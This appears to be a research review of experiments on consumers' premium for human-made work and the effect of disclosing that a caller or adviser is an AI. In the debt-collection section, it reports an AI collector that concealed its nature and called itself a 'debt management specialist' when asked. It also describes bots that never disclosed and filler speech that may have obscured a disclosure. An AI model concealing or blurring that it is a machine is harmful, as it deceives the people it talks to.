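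The two sets of results conflict on monetary value. In several of the Columbia experiments, the AI label lowered the estimated value of the first painting people saw, before they had anything to compare it with. In the last experiment, from 2023, the label cut estimated value by 62% and estimated production time by 77%. The drop in estimated time suggests one way to reconcile the findings. People may think a picture should cost less because it took less work, or because they expect other buyers to offer less, without liking it any less themselves. An estimate of what a painting is worth also isn't the same as the most a participant would pay for it.

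Side-by-side results may also arise because participants guess the purpose of the experiment and give the answer they think is expected or respectable. Shoppers in a gallery have less reason to please anyone, so part of the gain for human art could disappear outside the laboratory. But Granulo and colleagues found the tattoo result again when each participant read about only a human or only a robot. The preference for human work therefore does not always depend on a direct comparison, at least when the purchase is as personal as a tattoo.

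The Columbia team ran its first two experiments in 2017 and 2018, when few people had seen AI make a picture, yet the preference has persisted even though image generators have improved greatly. East Carolina University's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) reports a recent study in which consumers again valued human-created work more.

If comparison drives much of the effect, a label's impact can depend on what else is for sale. On a website that sells only AI-made prints, a label on every print gives buyers nothing to compare, and Neef's results suggest that they would like the prints about as much as they would without labels. On a website that mixes human and AI prints, the labels would make human work more attractive, and AI sellers could lose customers even though nobody thought less of their pictures. A phone call is more like the AI-only website,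 because the caller deals with one agent at a time. But callers who have often spoken to human staff may compare the machine with the people they remember, and an experiment that shows participants a single picture for a few seconds can't measure that.

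## Experiments with real money or time at stake

Abel and Johnson measured how much money or time people would give up to finish a story, whereas the participants who rated mugs, posters and advertisements gave up nothing for the things they said they liked. In December 2024 they recruited 654 US adults for a reading task that paid $2.50 plus a 50-cent bonus. They stopped everyone halfway through a short story and asked how much of the bonus they would give up, or how many minutes of dull typing they would do, to read the ending.

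### One story, two authors

All participants first read a short biography of the author Jason Brown and were told that the unpublished story they were about to read was representative of his writing. OpenAI's GPT-4 had actually written the story in imitation of Brown, with a plot about a professor who struggles with the rise of AI. The researchers told a random half of the participants that ChatGPT was the author and let the other half believe it was Brown. Both groups read the same text, so any difference in their responses is an effect of the label.

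The story broke off as the professor began replying to a student who had used AI for her assignment. Readers used one slider to offer money for the ending and another to offer time, from zero to six minutes of transcribing text. Following the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, the researchers then drew at random whether money or time would count and how much the ending would require. The draw came out at one minute of transcribing. Of the 654 readers, 542 had offered at least that much time, so they went on to the ending.

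The table shows the average among readers who thought Brown was the author and the change when readers thought it was ChatGPT. The 95% confidence intervals follow from the paper's standard errors:

| Measure | Brown as author | Change with ChatGPT as author | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money offered for the ending (cents) | 18.0 | −0.2 | −2.8 to +2.3 |
| Typing offered for the ending (minutes) | 2.34 | −0.04 | −0.29 to +0.21 |
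| Time spent on the first half (seconds) | 162 | −4 | −17 to +9 |
| "The narrator sounds authentic" (0 to 10) | 6.9 | −0.8 | −1.1 to −0.4 |
| Deserves a top literary journal (0 to 10) | 4.6 | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.4 |
| Idea is creative and original (0 to 10) | 6.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 to −0.1 |

The AI label lowered the story's score on an index of all seven ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, far more than chance would explain. It hardly changed offers of money and work. Abel and Johnson conclude with 95% confidence that any effect of the label on these offers is smaller than 0.18 standard deviations. For money, the confidence interval includes drops of up to 2.8 cents, or 15% of the average offer, so the experiment could have missed a human premium of 10%.

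The evidence that the label lowered ratings but not offers is also weaker than it looks. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more for the ending. If that relationship also holds for rating changes caused by the label, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings should lower offers by about 1.3 cents. The interval for the label's effect on offers includes both a 1.3-cent drop and zero, so the experiment doesn't show whether the label leaves payments unchanged or lowers them by as much as the poorer ratings imply.

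After readers had made their offers, Abel and Johnson asked whether they would have offered a different amount if the author had been human instead of AI, or the reverse. Among the 36.6% who said they would pay more for human writing, ratings were 0.5 standard deviations lower and reading times somewhat shorter under the AI label. Yet these readers offered about the same amount of money and typing under either label. This is the paper's most direct evidence that people misjudge their own behaviour, but it comes from only about 240 readers. If their offers varied as much as everyone else's, the margin of error for money is about 4 cents either way, nearly a quarter of the average offer.

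Some of these readers may also have had a good reason not to pay more. Asked why they valued human writing, 81% said it was more meaningful, and 64% said they cared about the livelihood of human writers. But the researchers deducted the price from the reader's own bonus, and the paper doesn't mention passing the money on to Brown, so offering more would probably not have supported any writer.

### Halfway through the story

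Abel and Johnson acknowledge that readers made their offers halfway through the story. Someone who dislikes the idea of AI fiction may never open an AI story, but may still want to know how one ends after reading half of it. If offers mostly reflect curiosity about the plot, which is similar under both labels, the design will understate how much people care about the author when they choose what to read.

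The paper answers this objection with reading time. Readers could hurry from the first line, and the AI label reduced the time they spent on the first half by only about 2%. But they had agreed to do the task for pay and had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, whereas someone browsing in a bookshop can put the book back. Readers in the AI group were also less likely to remember a detail of the story (80% versus 86%), so they may have read it less closely in about the same time.

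Two other features could have hidden a difference. The sliders started at the mean value, which may have drawn both groups towards the same number. The label also changed what readers expected to happen next. Of those who credited Brown, 35% thought the professor would turn to AI for his own writing, compared with about 43% of those who credited ChatGPT. The groups were bidding for slightly different imagined endings, so a reader who found the AI's version more intriguing might have offered more for it despite disliking the author.

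Disappointed readers could also have paid for the ending but put less effort into the typing. The paper found no sign of this. Readers in the AI group typed more words in their minute than those in the other group, although the difference is no longer distinguishable from chance once extreme values are capped.

### A market for computer games

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment involved 1,025 people across three studies. Buyers chose before they had invested much in the product, and in most cases a real person had made it and stood to earn from it. In the first study, 296 people each designed three small computer games and then became buyers of one another's games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as falling blocks, and improved it through three rounds of messages to an AI coding agent. For comparison, another AI model wrote a single paragraph of instructions for the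 same coding agent, with no chance to test or revise the result.

Buyers tried a new game and the basic game it was based on, then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play the new one for at least a minute instead of the basic one. In the second study, another 180 people with jobs in creative industries designed games. In the third, 549 people who had not designed any bought games from all these sources. The researchers told some buyers how each game was made (the disclosed arm) and gave others no information about individual games (the blind arm).

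AI-designed games fetched 6.8 cents more than human-designed ones in the blind arm and 6.0 cents more in the disclosed arm. Buyers in the blind arm couldn't tell which games were which, so the AI's lead there reflects quality alone. In the disclosed arm any human premium would have cut into that lead. The premium is therefore the difference between the two:

human premium = AI's lead without labels − AI's lead with labels = 6.8 − 6.0 = 0.8 cents

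That is about 2% of the 37 cents that buyers in the first study offered for the average human-designed game. With a p-value of 0.79, a difference this large would be common even if buyers didn't care who designed a game. The 95% interval for the premium, calculated from the p-value, is roughly −5 to +7 cents. Human designers would have needed a premium of 6.8 cents to match the AI, about the top of that range.

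Taken alone, the first study allows for a larger premium. The AI's lead fell from 11.8 cents to 7.5 with disclosure, a premium of 4.3 cents (interval about −4 to +13). With disclosure, offers were 3.4 cents lower for human-designed games and 7.7 cents lower for AI-designed ones, so any shift looks more like a penalty for AI than a bonus for people. The third study found no sign of either.

Several features should have made a human premium easier to find. Buyers in the first study had just done the designers' job themselves and knew how much effort it took. Many buyers also saw games of both kinds, and the Columbia experiments on paintings found that people rated human work higher when they saw both. Buyers who received a label recalled it correctly 92.8% of the time.

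Designers received whatever amount the buyer stated, whether or not the buyer bought the game. If all prices from 0 to 100 cents are equally likely, a buyer who overstated their value by 20 cents would lose 2 cents on average and give the designer an extra 20 cents. In the third study, the researchers told one group of buyers about this payment and told another that their answers wouldn't affect what the designer earned. The AI's lead didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Buyers may not have worked out how little it would cost them to be generous, but the result doesn't support the idea that people pay more for human work once they know the maker will benefit.

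### How human were the human games?

The AI coding agent wrote the code for every game, including those with a human designer. Amateurs contributed about 60 words of instructions per game and professionals about 89, while the AI working alone wrote 235. The disclosed label described a human-designed game as the work of another participant "who worked with an AI". So the 0.8 cents measures the value of having some human direction instead of none. A buyer who would pay extra for a game that a person programmed by hand might pay no more for a human-directed game than for one the AI made alone.

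In the Reuters Institute's survey, comfort with news fell more from AI-assisted to entirely AI-made than from entirely human-made to AI-assisted. The larger drop is closer to the comparison in the game market, so the survey might have led one to expect that human involvement would matter there. But a journalist with some help from AI still does most of the work, whereas the game designers mainly supplied ideas.

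Before seeing the AI's attempt, amateur designers predicted that their own game would fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professional designers predicted 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game. People surveyed about human and AI work usually haven't seen specific examples of either, so they may be as wrong about quality as these designers were. If so, part of their stated premium for human work would disappear once they saw the products.

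Conlon and Schwardmann warn that their findings, which come from small, cheap products that are quickly used up, may not carry over to music or books, where a few stars dominate the market. They also leave open the possibility that familiarity between maker and buyer could create a premium even though a label alone does not.

### Auctions of art prints

Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024), in *Valuing AI Art*, planned to sell small art prints to students at Newcastle University in second-price (Vickrey) auctions. Four bidders at a time would submit sealed bids for a print, and the highest bidder would win and pay the second-highest bid. As in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, a bidder's best strategy is to bid what the print is worth to them. Each group would go through ten auctions, one of which, drawn at random, would count.

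The analysis plan for *Valuing AI Art* (2024) specified four groups of bidders. Each group would bid on either human or AI images, and would either be told or not be told who made them. This two-by-two design separates the effect of the label from the effect of the image's quality. The researchers would start with 100 human images from a public-domain collection and 100 from the image generator Midjourney, discard those whose origin online participants could guess, and match the remaining human and AI images on the price that people said they would pay. They predicted that the AI label would lower bids and the human label would raise them.

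The title of their 2025 working paper states the opposite: *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*. Indifference in an auction with real money is a stronger result than indifference on a rating scale, but the planned sample was small, at 240 students, or 60 in each group. The plan for a follow-up, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), gives the standard deviation of bids in the labelled groups as £2.33. With that spread and 60 bidders per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about £1.20, so this one could easily have missed a premium of 50 pence for human work.

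The choice of pictures also limits what "human" could mean to a bidder. The plan excluded signed pictures and any that the researchers recognised as famous. The human pictures came from the public domain, so buying a print didn't support an artist. Bidders could learn that a person had made the image, but not who that person was, which matters to many art buyers.

For the follow-up, the researchers planned to test the same question on a broader public by recruiting 1,068 people in the UK, giving each £12 to bid with, and auctioning either art prints or mugs with a haiku printed on them. With 252 bidders in each of four groups, the auctions could reliably detect a difference as small as about 58 pence, half the smallest difference the student auctions could detect. The researchers again predicted lower bids under the AI label. This time they told every bidder who had made the picture or poem,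 so a difference in bids could partly reflect any remaining difference in appeal. Hamburg University of Technology's *A Silver Lining?* (2026) announced the resulting paper by Tom Lane, Harry Pickard, Matthew Walker and Timo Heinrich on 23 July 2026. The old title stated a conclusion, but the new one is phrased as a question and doesn't show which way the bids went.

### One copy or many

A different experiment on art prints did find an advantage for human work, which gained more value from exclusivity than AI-generated work did. The economist Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for prints and varied how much AI had been involved and how many copies existed. Imas reports in *What will be scarce?* that being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work and 21% to that of AI-generated work. His summary gives neither the number of bidders nor a margin of error, so it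 isn't clear how precise the percentages are.

These figures are gains from exclusivity, and calculating a human premium from them requires knowing what the prints were worth when many copies existed. If a human print and an AI print were each worth $10 then, they would be worth $14.40 and $12.10 as single copies, and a premium of $2.30 would appear where there was none before. But if bidders preferred the AI picture and valued it at $12 when many copies existed, it would be worth $14.52 as a single copy. That is slightly more than the human print, even though exclusivity added more to the human print's value.

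Imas's explanation is that people see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, however many copies the seller says there are. People do appear to value exclusivity for its own sake. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2024) found that people would pay more for a good when others were explicitly barred from getting it. Auction bids also rose when the researchers randomly excluded some people from bidding. Status is an unlikely motive because participants were anonymous, and the exclusion couldn't have signaled quality because it was random.

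If that is right, buyers of human art may be paying for confidence that nobody else will own the same thing, and treating human authorship as a sort of guarantee. An artist who sold unlimited prints would then earn no such premium. A seller of AI pictures should be able to narrow the gap by proving that the file no longer existed and that the model could not produce it again. Nobody would also pay less for a picture just because a machine had made it. But the handmade effect suggests other motives, such as wanting to give something that carries its maker's love, and Imas and Mandel's percentages can't rule those out.

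### Advice and comfort

Conlon and Schwardmann liken their result to research by Logg, Minson and Moore on advice, in which people favoured an algorithm's judgement over a human's when the choice was real rather than hypothetical. Researchers can measure how much people use advice without asking about their preferences. A participant estimates an answer, sees advice and may then revise the estimate, earning more the closer the final estimate is to the truth. If the first estimate is 100, the advice is 140 and the final estimate is 120, the participant has moved halfway towards the advice. Researchers can label identical advice "human" or "algorithm" to see which source people rely on more.

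However, people want advice mainly because they want to be right. Someone who follows the algorithm may expect it to be more accurate, yet still prefer to talk to a person if the two were equally good. A strong tendency to use algorithmic advice therefore doesn't show that the human premium is zero, but it does show that a stated preference for a human adviser can be a poor guide to whose advice people will follow when mistakes cost them money.

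Emotional support is the closest thing to a counterexample in this literature. In the card-deck experiment by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, people chose humans more often even though the AI's replies earned higher ratings, so those who chose a human may have given up a better reply. But they paid nothing to choose a human, and they wouldn't have seen the choice as a sacrifice unless they already knew that the AI's replies tended to be better.

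An experimenter could measure demand for human service in waiting time by offering an AI's reply at once or a human's after a delay, and lengthening the delay until the person switched to the AI. Someone who would wait ten minutes but not twenty values the human's reply, over and above the AI's, at between ten and twenty minutes of their time. To isolate the preference for a human, the replies would have to be equally good and the participants would have to believe they were. The delay would also have to be real, because people answering a questionnaire about waiting don't have to wait.

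### Comparing the results

The experiments differ in nearly everything that might create a human premium:

| Experiment | What people bought | Most they could spend | Did the maker earn from it? | Copies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel and Johnson | End of a short story | 50 cents or 6 minutes' typing | No arrangement for it | A text, easily copied | Premium of 0.2 cents (−2.3 to +2.8) |
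| Conlon and Schwardmann | A minute or more of a computer game | $1 | In some groups | A digital game, easily copied | Premium of 0.8 cents (about −5 to +7) |
| Lane and colleagues | Small art print | About £10 to £15 (planned) | No, public-domain images | A print of a copyable image | "Indifference", in the paper's title |
| Imas and Mandel, in Imas | Art print | Not reported | Not reported | One or many | Exclusivity adds 44% to human work, 21% to AI work |

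Bigger stakes don't seem to reveal a premium for human work, since it is no clearer in auctions where people bid pounds than in experiments where they offer a few cents. Paying the maker made no visible difference in the only experiment that varied it. Uniqueness is the only feature in the table associated with an advantage for human work, and only one experiment supports that link.

In these experiments, telling buyers whether an anonymous person or a machine made a piece of cheap, easily copied entertainment changed what they paid by little or nothing on average. In the two experiments with published margins of error, a premium for human work above roughly a fifth of the price is unlikely. This casts doubt on the idea that most people would pay a lot more for human-made content of this kind, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent. The two experiments could not have detected a premium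 of 5% or 10%, which would matter to a publisher.

People with opposite tastes could also offset each other in the averages. A large group of AI enthusiasts is unlikely, though, since only 1.5% of Abel and Johnson's readers said they would have paid more for AI writing.

Results may differ for objects that a person has physically made. In the study by Song, He and Jiang, the word "handmade" raised or lowered real bids for a woollen coaster, depending on whether bidders felt in control of their lives. A printed picture or a story on a screen bears no physical trace of a person's hand, whichever label it has.

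None of the experiments in the table sold a service. People can read a story or buy a game without dealing with its maker, but a caller who pays for a human agent is buying that person's attention during the call. That attention is scarce because it can't be copied, and an agent can talk to only one customer at a time. If scarcity is what raises bids for a unique human print, it could also raise the value of a human agent. But callers may just want their problem solved, as the surveys about better automation suggest, and a human agent may command no larger a premium than a human-made game did.

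## Field experiments that reveal a caller is a machine

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) found that customers bought 79.7% less when a sales bot began its calls by identifying itself as a machine than when it didn't. An AI label had made little or no difference to what people paid for stories and games, but the sales bot's customers had to talk to the machine to hear the offer.

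The study is a field experiment in which the researchers randomly assigned people to different treatments during a financial company's ordinary phone sales. It predates large language models. The bots followed a tight script, and few people at the time had ever had a useful conversation with a machine.

### Selling loan renewals by phone

The calls offered customers a loan renewal. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an attractive offer that customers answered within a minute. The promotion lasted 24 hours, according to *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset* (Sisodiya, 2025), a student project that reanalyses the data.

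Luo and colleagues randomly divided more than 6,200 customers into six groups. Human workers called two of the groups and bots called the other four. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), an announcement from the journal's publisher, explains when each group learned that it had been talking to a bot. The table sets the undisclosed bot's sales at 100 and shows what the other callers would sell in the same number of calls:

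| Caller | When the customer learned it was a bot | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient worker | Does not apply | About 100 |
| Inexperienced worker | Does not apply | 20 to 25 |
| Bot | Never | 100 |
| Bot | Before the conversation | About 20 |
| Bot | After the conversation | More than when told before it |
| Bot | After deciding whether to buy | More than when told before the conversation |

The inexperienced workers' figure is a range because "four times more effective" can mean four or five times as many sales. Under either reading, early disclosure cut the bot's sales from the level of a proficient worker to about that of an inexperienced one.

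The 79.7% fall is relative to the original purchase rate. The absolute fall, in percentage points, depends on how many customers buy when they aren't told the caller is a bot. If 25 in 100 do, a 79.7% fall leaves about 5 buyers, a loss of 20 sales per 100 calls. If only 5 in 100 do, it leaves about 1, a loss of 4 sales. A company deciding whether bots are worth using after disclosure needs the absolute figure, because a call costs the same whether or not it ends in a sale.

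### Why customers turned the bot down

According to Luo and colleagues, customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and they bought less because they thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Sisodiya reports that the evidence came from surveys after the calls and from software that measured knowledge and empathy in the recordings. By the software's measure, the undisclosed bots did as well as proficient workers, so the researchers concluded that customers were reacting to their beliefs about machines rather than to poor service.

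The recordings are good evidence that the bots were competent at this script, but the survey answers are weaker evidence about customers' motives. A customer who cuts a call short hears less of what the caller knows, and one who has already refused may justify the refusal by giving the caller a low rating. In both cases, low ratings would accompany low sales without causing them.

The fall in purchases doesn't seem to be explained by people hanging up on robots. Disclosure shortened the calls considerably, but the fall held up when the researchers checked for unanswered calls and hang-ups. Customers who stayed on the line after hearing that the caller was a bot were probably more interested than average, which makes it more striking that they also bought less. But customers can also escape a sales call by saying "no" quickly and without explanation, which is less awkward with a machine than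 with a person. The Fox School of Business (2020), where Luo teaches, reports that customers had no problem being rude once they knew they were talking to a robot.

Customers may therefore have refused for at least three reasons: they valued human contact, they expected worse service from a machine, or they welcomed an easy way out of the call. The experiment can't separate these reasons. Customers who weren't told about a bot presumably assumed they were talking to a person or didn't think about it, so the experiment measures the effect of replacing a false or vague belief about the caller with a true one.

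The fall in sales also doesn't measure a human premium, because customers who refused the bot didn't get a human instead. They either went without a renewal or had to arrange one themselves. Whether the lost sales left customers worse off is a separate question that matters for disclosure rules.

### Telling customers later

Luo and colleagues found that later disclosure reduced the effect. This is unsurprising for customers who learned that the caller was a bot only after deciding, since the information came too late to change their decision. Their purchases show how well an undisclosed bot sells, but don't show whether they minded dealing with one.

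Customers who learned that the caller was a machine after the conversation, but before deciding, could still refuse, yet they bought more than customers who knew from the start. If most people objected on principle to doing business with a machine, this group would have refused too. These customers had also heard the whole offer and could judge the bot by what it had said, which fits the idea that early disclosure reduces sales mainly by lowering expectations.

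However, a wish for human contact would produce the same result. Even someone who would have paid to talk to a human has no reason to refuse the loan after the conversation, because they have already talked to the machine. Some customers may also have felt committed after listening politely for a minute.

Early disclosure also did less harm among customers who had used AI apps before. The researchers couldn't assign this experience at random, and people who choose to use AI apps may have been more comfortable with machines to begin with. If using AI does change people's reactions, disclosure should reduce sales far less today, now that more than a billion people use it. But the 2019 result is weaker evidence of how reactions will change if the difference only reflects who adopted AI early.

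### Calls that offer work

A larger experiment in China found a much smaller effect. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with YunYou Freight, a platform that matches truck drivers with loads. A bot called 11,000 drivers, asked whether they still drove a certain route and offered them a load. The researchers varied whether the bot said it was a bot and whether it used interjections ("well", "super") or fillers such as "that, uh".

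Xu and colleagues' online appendix gives the full results for 10,703 drivers. These rates come from its regressions, which adjust for features of the truck, the load and the route:

| How the bot spoke | Disclosed? | Drivers who responded (%) | Drivers interested in the load (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | No | 85.0 | 35.4 |
| Plainly | Yes | 73.9 | 36.2 |
| With interjections | No | 90.6 | 45.5 |
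| With fillers | No | 92.3 | 55.1 |
| With both | No | 92.3 | 48.7 |
| With both | Yes | 86.8 | 50.4 |

The paper's abstract reports that disclosure reduced the probability of a response by around 11%, which is an absolute change of 11.1 percentage points. The relative reduction is 13%, which is the figure to compare with the 79.7% from the sales calls.

Disclosure didn't reduce the share of drivers who wanted the work. With a plain-speaking bot, interest was 0.8 percentage points higher after disclosure (95% interval roughly −2.4 to +4.0). A relative fall as large as the one in the sales calls would have cut interest from 35% to 7%.

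The two results fit together if the drivers who dropped out were mostly ones who would have declined the load anyway. Among drivers who responded, the share who were interested rose from about 42% to 49% after disclosure, as it would if mostly uninterested drivers had dropped out. Drivers heard the disclosure only after picking up, so the fall in responses must come from people who answered but didn't continue the conversation. Many of them may have used the disclosure as a reason to end a call they had no use for.

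The two kinds of call differ in what the person answering can gain. Drivers on a freight platform are looking for loads, so a call about one is a chance to earn money. Customers who get an unexpected sales call may suspect a trick, and a machine's voice can strengthen that suspicion. Drivers also commit to nothing by showing interest, whereas the loan customers had to give the machine a final answer. In the recorded calls, the bot told drivers that someone else would discuss the price later, so drivers who preferred to negotiate with a person lost nothing by talking to the bot first.

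The outcomes also differ, because Luo and colleagues counted purchases and Xu and colleagues counted expressions of interest. A driver who expresses interest on the phone may still turn the load down over the price, so disclosure could have affected how many loads drivers carried without affecting how many expressed interest.

The disclosure was also vague. The disclosed bot introduced itself as "an AI customer service from YunYou Logistics", using a Chinese term that literally means "intelligent customer service". In its next line it called itself "the dispatcher", as the undisclosed bot did. Some drivers may have missed the first phrase or taken the second to mean that a person had come on the line. A plain statement such as "I am a computer program" might have had a larger effect.

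### Making a disclosed bot sound human

Human-like speech offset most of the loss from disclosure. The bot that disclosed it was an AI but used fillers and interjections got about as many responses as a plain-speaking bot that didn't disclose, and interest in the load was 15 points higher. Disclosure still reduced responses to the human-like bot by 5.5 points, about half the drop it caused when the bot spoke plainly.

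Xu and colleagues suggest that human-like speech builds trust. Their evidence is that the share of drivers willing to give the bot information about themselves rose from about 50% to 61% when it used fillers. Disclosure alone lowered this share by 2.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The fillers may instead have made drivers doubt or forget the disclosure they had just heard, because a voice that hesitates and says "uh" sounds like a person. In that case, the fillers restored the response rate by undoing the disclosure, without making drivers more at ease with a machine. Asking drivers after the call whether they had spoken to a person or a machine would help decide between the two explanations.

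The platform has since adopted the human-like speech. In a follow-up on 572 drivers, responses were 6.8 points higher and interest in loads was 12.4 points higher after the change. This comparison has no control group, so other changes on the platform could explain some of the increase.

### Experiments that also use false labels

Neither call experiment had human callers pose as bots. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) included the equivalent case, human feedback attributed to an AI, in a field experiment with 265 employees at a large financial services company. The researchers separately randomised whether an AI or a human manager gave feedback on each person's work and which of the two the company named as the source.

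Feedback generated by the AI raised job performance by 12.9% compared with feedback from managers. The AI found more mistakes and suggested more ways to correct each one. Believing that the feedback came from an AI lowered performance by 5.4%, whether or not it did. If the two effects multiply, performance would still be about 7% higher with honestly labelled AI feedback than with honestly labelled human feedback (1.129 × 0.946 = 1.068).

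These quality and label effects come from a workplace, where employees can't end their feedback the way a customer can end a call. That may be one reason the label did much less damage than in the loan calls, though job performance and purchases are hard to compare. Employees told that the feedback came from an AI trusted its quality less and worried more about losing their jobs to machines. A customer renewing a loan has no job at stake in the call, so part of the 5.4% doesn't apply to customer service. The label did less harm to employees who had been with the company longer, which the researchers attribute to their stronger networks and support within the firm.

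*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports a behavioural experiment, not a field trial. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Each participant played with a person or a bot and was told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing with a bot.

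Nobody was selling anything in this game, and participants could see whether their partner cooperated. Yet seeing a bot cooperate round after round didn't remove their initial bias. This is some evidence against the idea that disclosure hurts only because people expect bad service, and that good service will correct the mistake. Among the loan customers, by contrast, those with experience of AI reacted less. Players may feel less guilt about betraying a machine, and learning that it cooperates wouldn't change that.

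### Disclosing that people are involved

Some services combine a chatbot with human staff who step in when it can't answer. A disclosure can then reveal that people are reading customers' messages, which customers may not expect. In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) found that customers who knew humans were involved wrote more as they would to a person. The researchers attribute this to customers wanting to make a good impression on whoever might be reading.

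The change made the service work less well, because the AI could handle fewer of these more conversational messages by itself and passed more of them to employees, which increased their workload. Customers in the loan calls became curt when they learned that the caller was a machine, whereas customers here put more effort into their messages once they knew that people were involved. Both results show that disclosure can change how customers behave, and therefore the quality of the service they get.

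### What debtors were told

Choi and colleagues compared human and AI callers in debt collection, using data from a Chinese online lender between 2021 and 2023. The AI's scripts didn't disclose that it was an AI, so the study isn't a disclosure experiment. The AI confirmed the borrower's name, named the lender and asked for payment within two hours. When borrowers asked whether they were talking to a chatbot or a human, it said it was a "debt management specialist". One borrower pressed the question, and the AI referred him to customer service and ended the call.

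Many borrowers must have known anyway that the caller was a machine, because the AI had a synthetic voice that Choi and colleagues describe as "easily recognized as not human". The comparison therefore mixes the effect of recognising a machine with the effect of the machine's limited abilities. The AI sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and answered from prepared lines.

In one part of the study, the lender randomly assigned borrowers who were late for the second time either to human callers throughout or to AI callers for the first few days, with humans taking over on day 6. The table shows how much of the overdue amount the lender had collected, after a small discount for late arrival. The gaps adjust for the calendar month:

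| Days past due | AI first (%) | Humans throughout (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 38.9 | 51.0 | 12.1 |
| 10 | 61.2 | 63.5 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 80.2 | 80.9 | 0.7 |

Humans made up most of the difference within days, but a small gap remained a year later. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also one to two percentage points more likely to miss each of their next twelve payments. Borrowers whose first call from a human came on a weekend or from an inexperienced worker paid less at first but soon caught up. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that contact from an AI does special damage. They caution, however, that even these weaker human calls worked much better than the AI's, so an equally ineffective person might have done the same harm.

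AI calls were about as likely as human calls to end within ten seconds. But they were 31 seconds shorter on average after adjusting for the time of day, and borrowers promised to pay on them 21 percentage points less often. Borrowers also broke promises to the AI more often, and those who had promised a human were 20 percentage points more likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who had promised the AI.

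Some of the gap comes from the machine's abilities and the way the lender used it. Human callers rang each borrower 29% more often than the AI did on the first day of calls. Improvements to the AI between August and October 2021, mainly in understanding speech, raised collections over the first five days by about three points, a quarter of the 12-point gap. The broken promises suggest that recognising a machine also mattered, because people may feel less bound by a promise made to one.

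These results don't show that borrowers preferred human callers. A borrower might choose a machine every time because it is easier to put off. Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* describes an online study in eleven European countries in which participants read a script of a call from either a human or an AI collector. Those who read the AI version felt less judged. The calls were imagined, so this is a stated reaction, but it doesn't contradict the repayment data, because people can be more comfortable with an AI collector and still pay it less.

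### When naming the AI helps

Naming an AI as the sender of a text message can even help to collect money. For *When is AI Superior to Human?*, Ma, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised field experiment on payment reminders for a service that customers pay for after using it. The reminders came from either an AI or a human sender and contained personally identifiable information, other information or none. Reminders from an AI sender with information that didn't identify the customer brought in the most payments. The researchers suggest that customers found these reminders less intrusive but still took them seriously.

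A sender has little room to be persuasive, sympathetic or hard to refuse in a text message, so a human has less of an advantage there than on the phone. A customer who merely forgot to pay may also prefer that no person knows. The lender's data are consistent with this, since the eventual gap on small debts that stayed with the AI was smallest among borrowers with good credit scores, who may have needed only a reminder.

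*Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* also reports a positive result, from a field experiment on social media and a survey experiment. Without disclosure, ads that ChatGPT wrote alone or with a person did at least as well as ads that people wrote without it. Disclosing ChatGPT's involvement improved consumers' responses, which the paper contrasts with the losses that Luo and colleagues found.

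Someone who scrolls past an advertisement doesn't have to talk to its author, trust the author with a loan decision or politely end a conversation. The positive result may therefore be due as much to the setting as to the newer technology. Researchers could separate the two by repeating the loan calls with a current voice agent and offering customers who refuse it the option to wait for a person. If most of those customers hung up instead, a wish for human contact could explain only a small part of the lost sales.

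## Choices and prices in real markets

The customers who turned down the loan bot couldn't ask for a person instead, but some job applicants in the Philippines could. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) let them choose between a human interviewer and an AI that identified itself as an AI, and 78% of those who chose took the AI.

In real markets, people often choose between human and machine service with a job, a fare or a purchase at stake. But outside an experiment, quality, price, speed and label all change together, so someone who picks the machine may be doing so for any of these reasons.

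### Job interviews with a machine

Between March and June 2025, PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits for large American and European companies, received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs paying about $280 to $435 a month. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to an AI interviewer (40,103), a human interviewer (13,557) or a choice between the two (13,396).

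The AI was a voice agent that followed the same interview guide as the firm's recruiters. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI, and that a human recruiter would review the conversation and decide whether to hire them. The table compares the two groups that had no choice:

| Outcome, as a share of all applicants | Human interviewer (%) | AI interviewer (%) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
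| Received a job offer | 8.70 | 9.73 | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63 | 6.62 | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62 | 5.42 | 17% |

AI interviews led to about ten more job offers per 1,000 applicants, and eight more people still in the job a month later. Applicants knew they were talking to an AI, so these figures combine the quality effect with the label effect. If the label did any harm, something else outweighed it. That may have been thoroughness, since the AI's interviews covered 6.8 topics on average and the recruiters' covered 5.5. Recruiters may also have been more lenient when reviewing a recording than after conducting the interview themselves.

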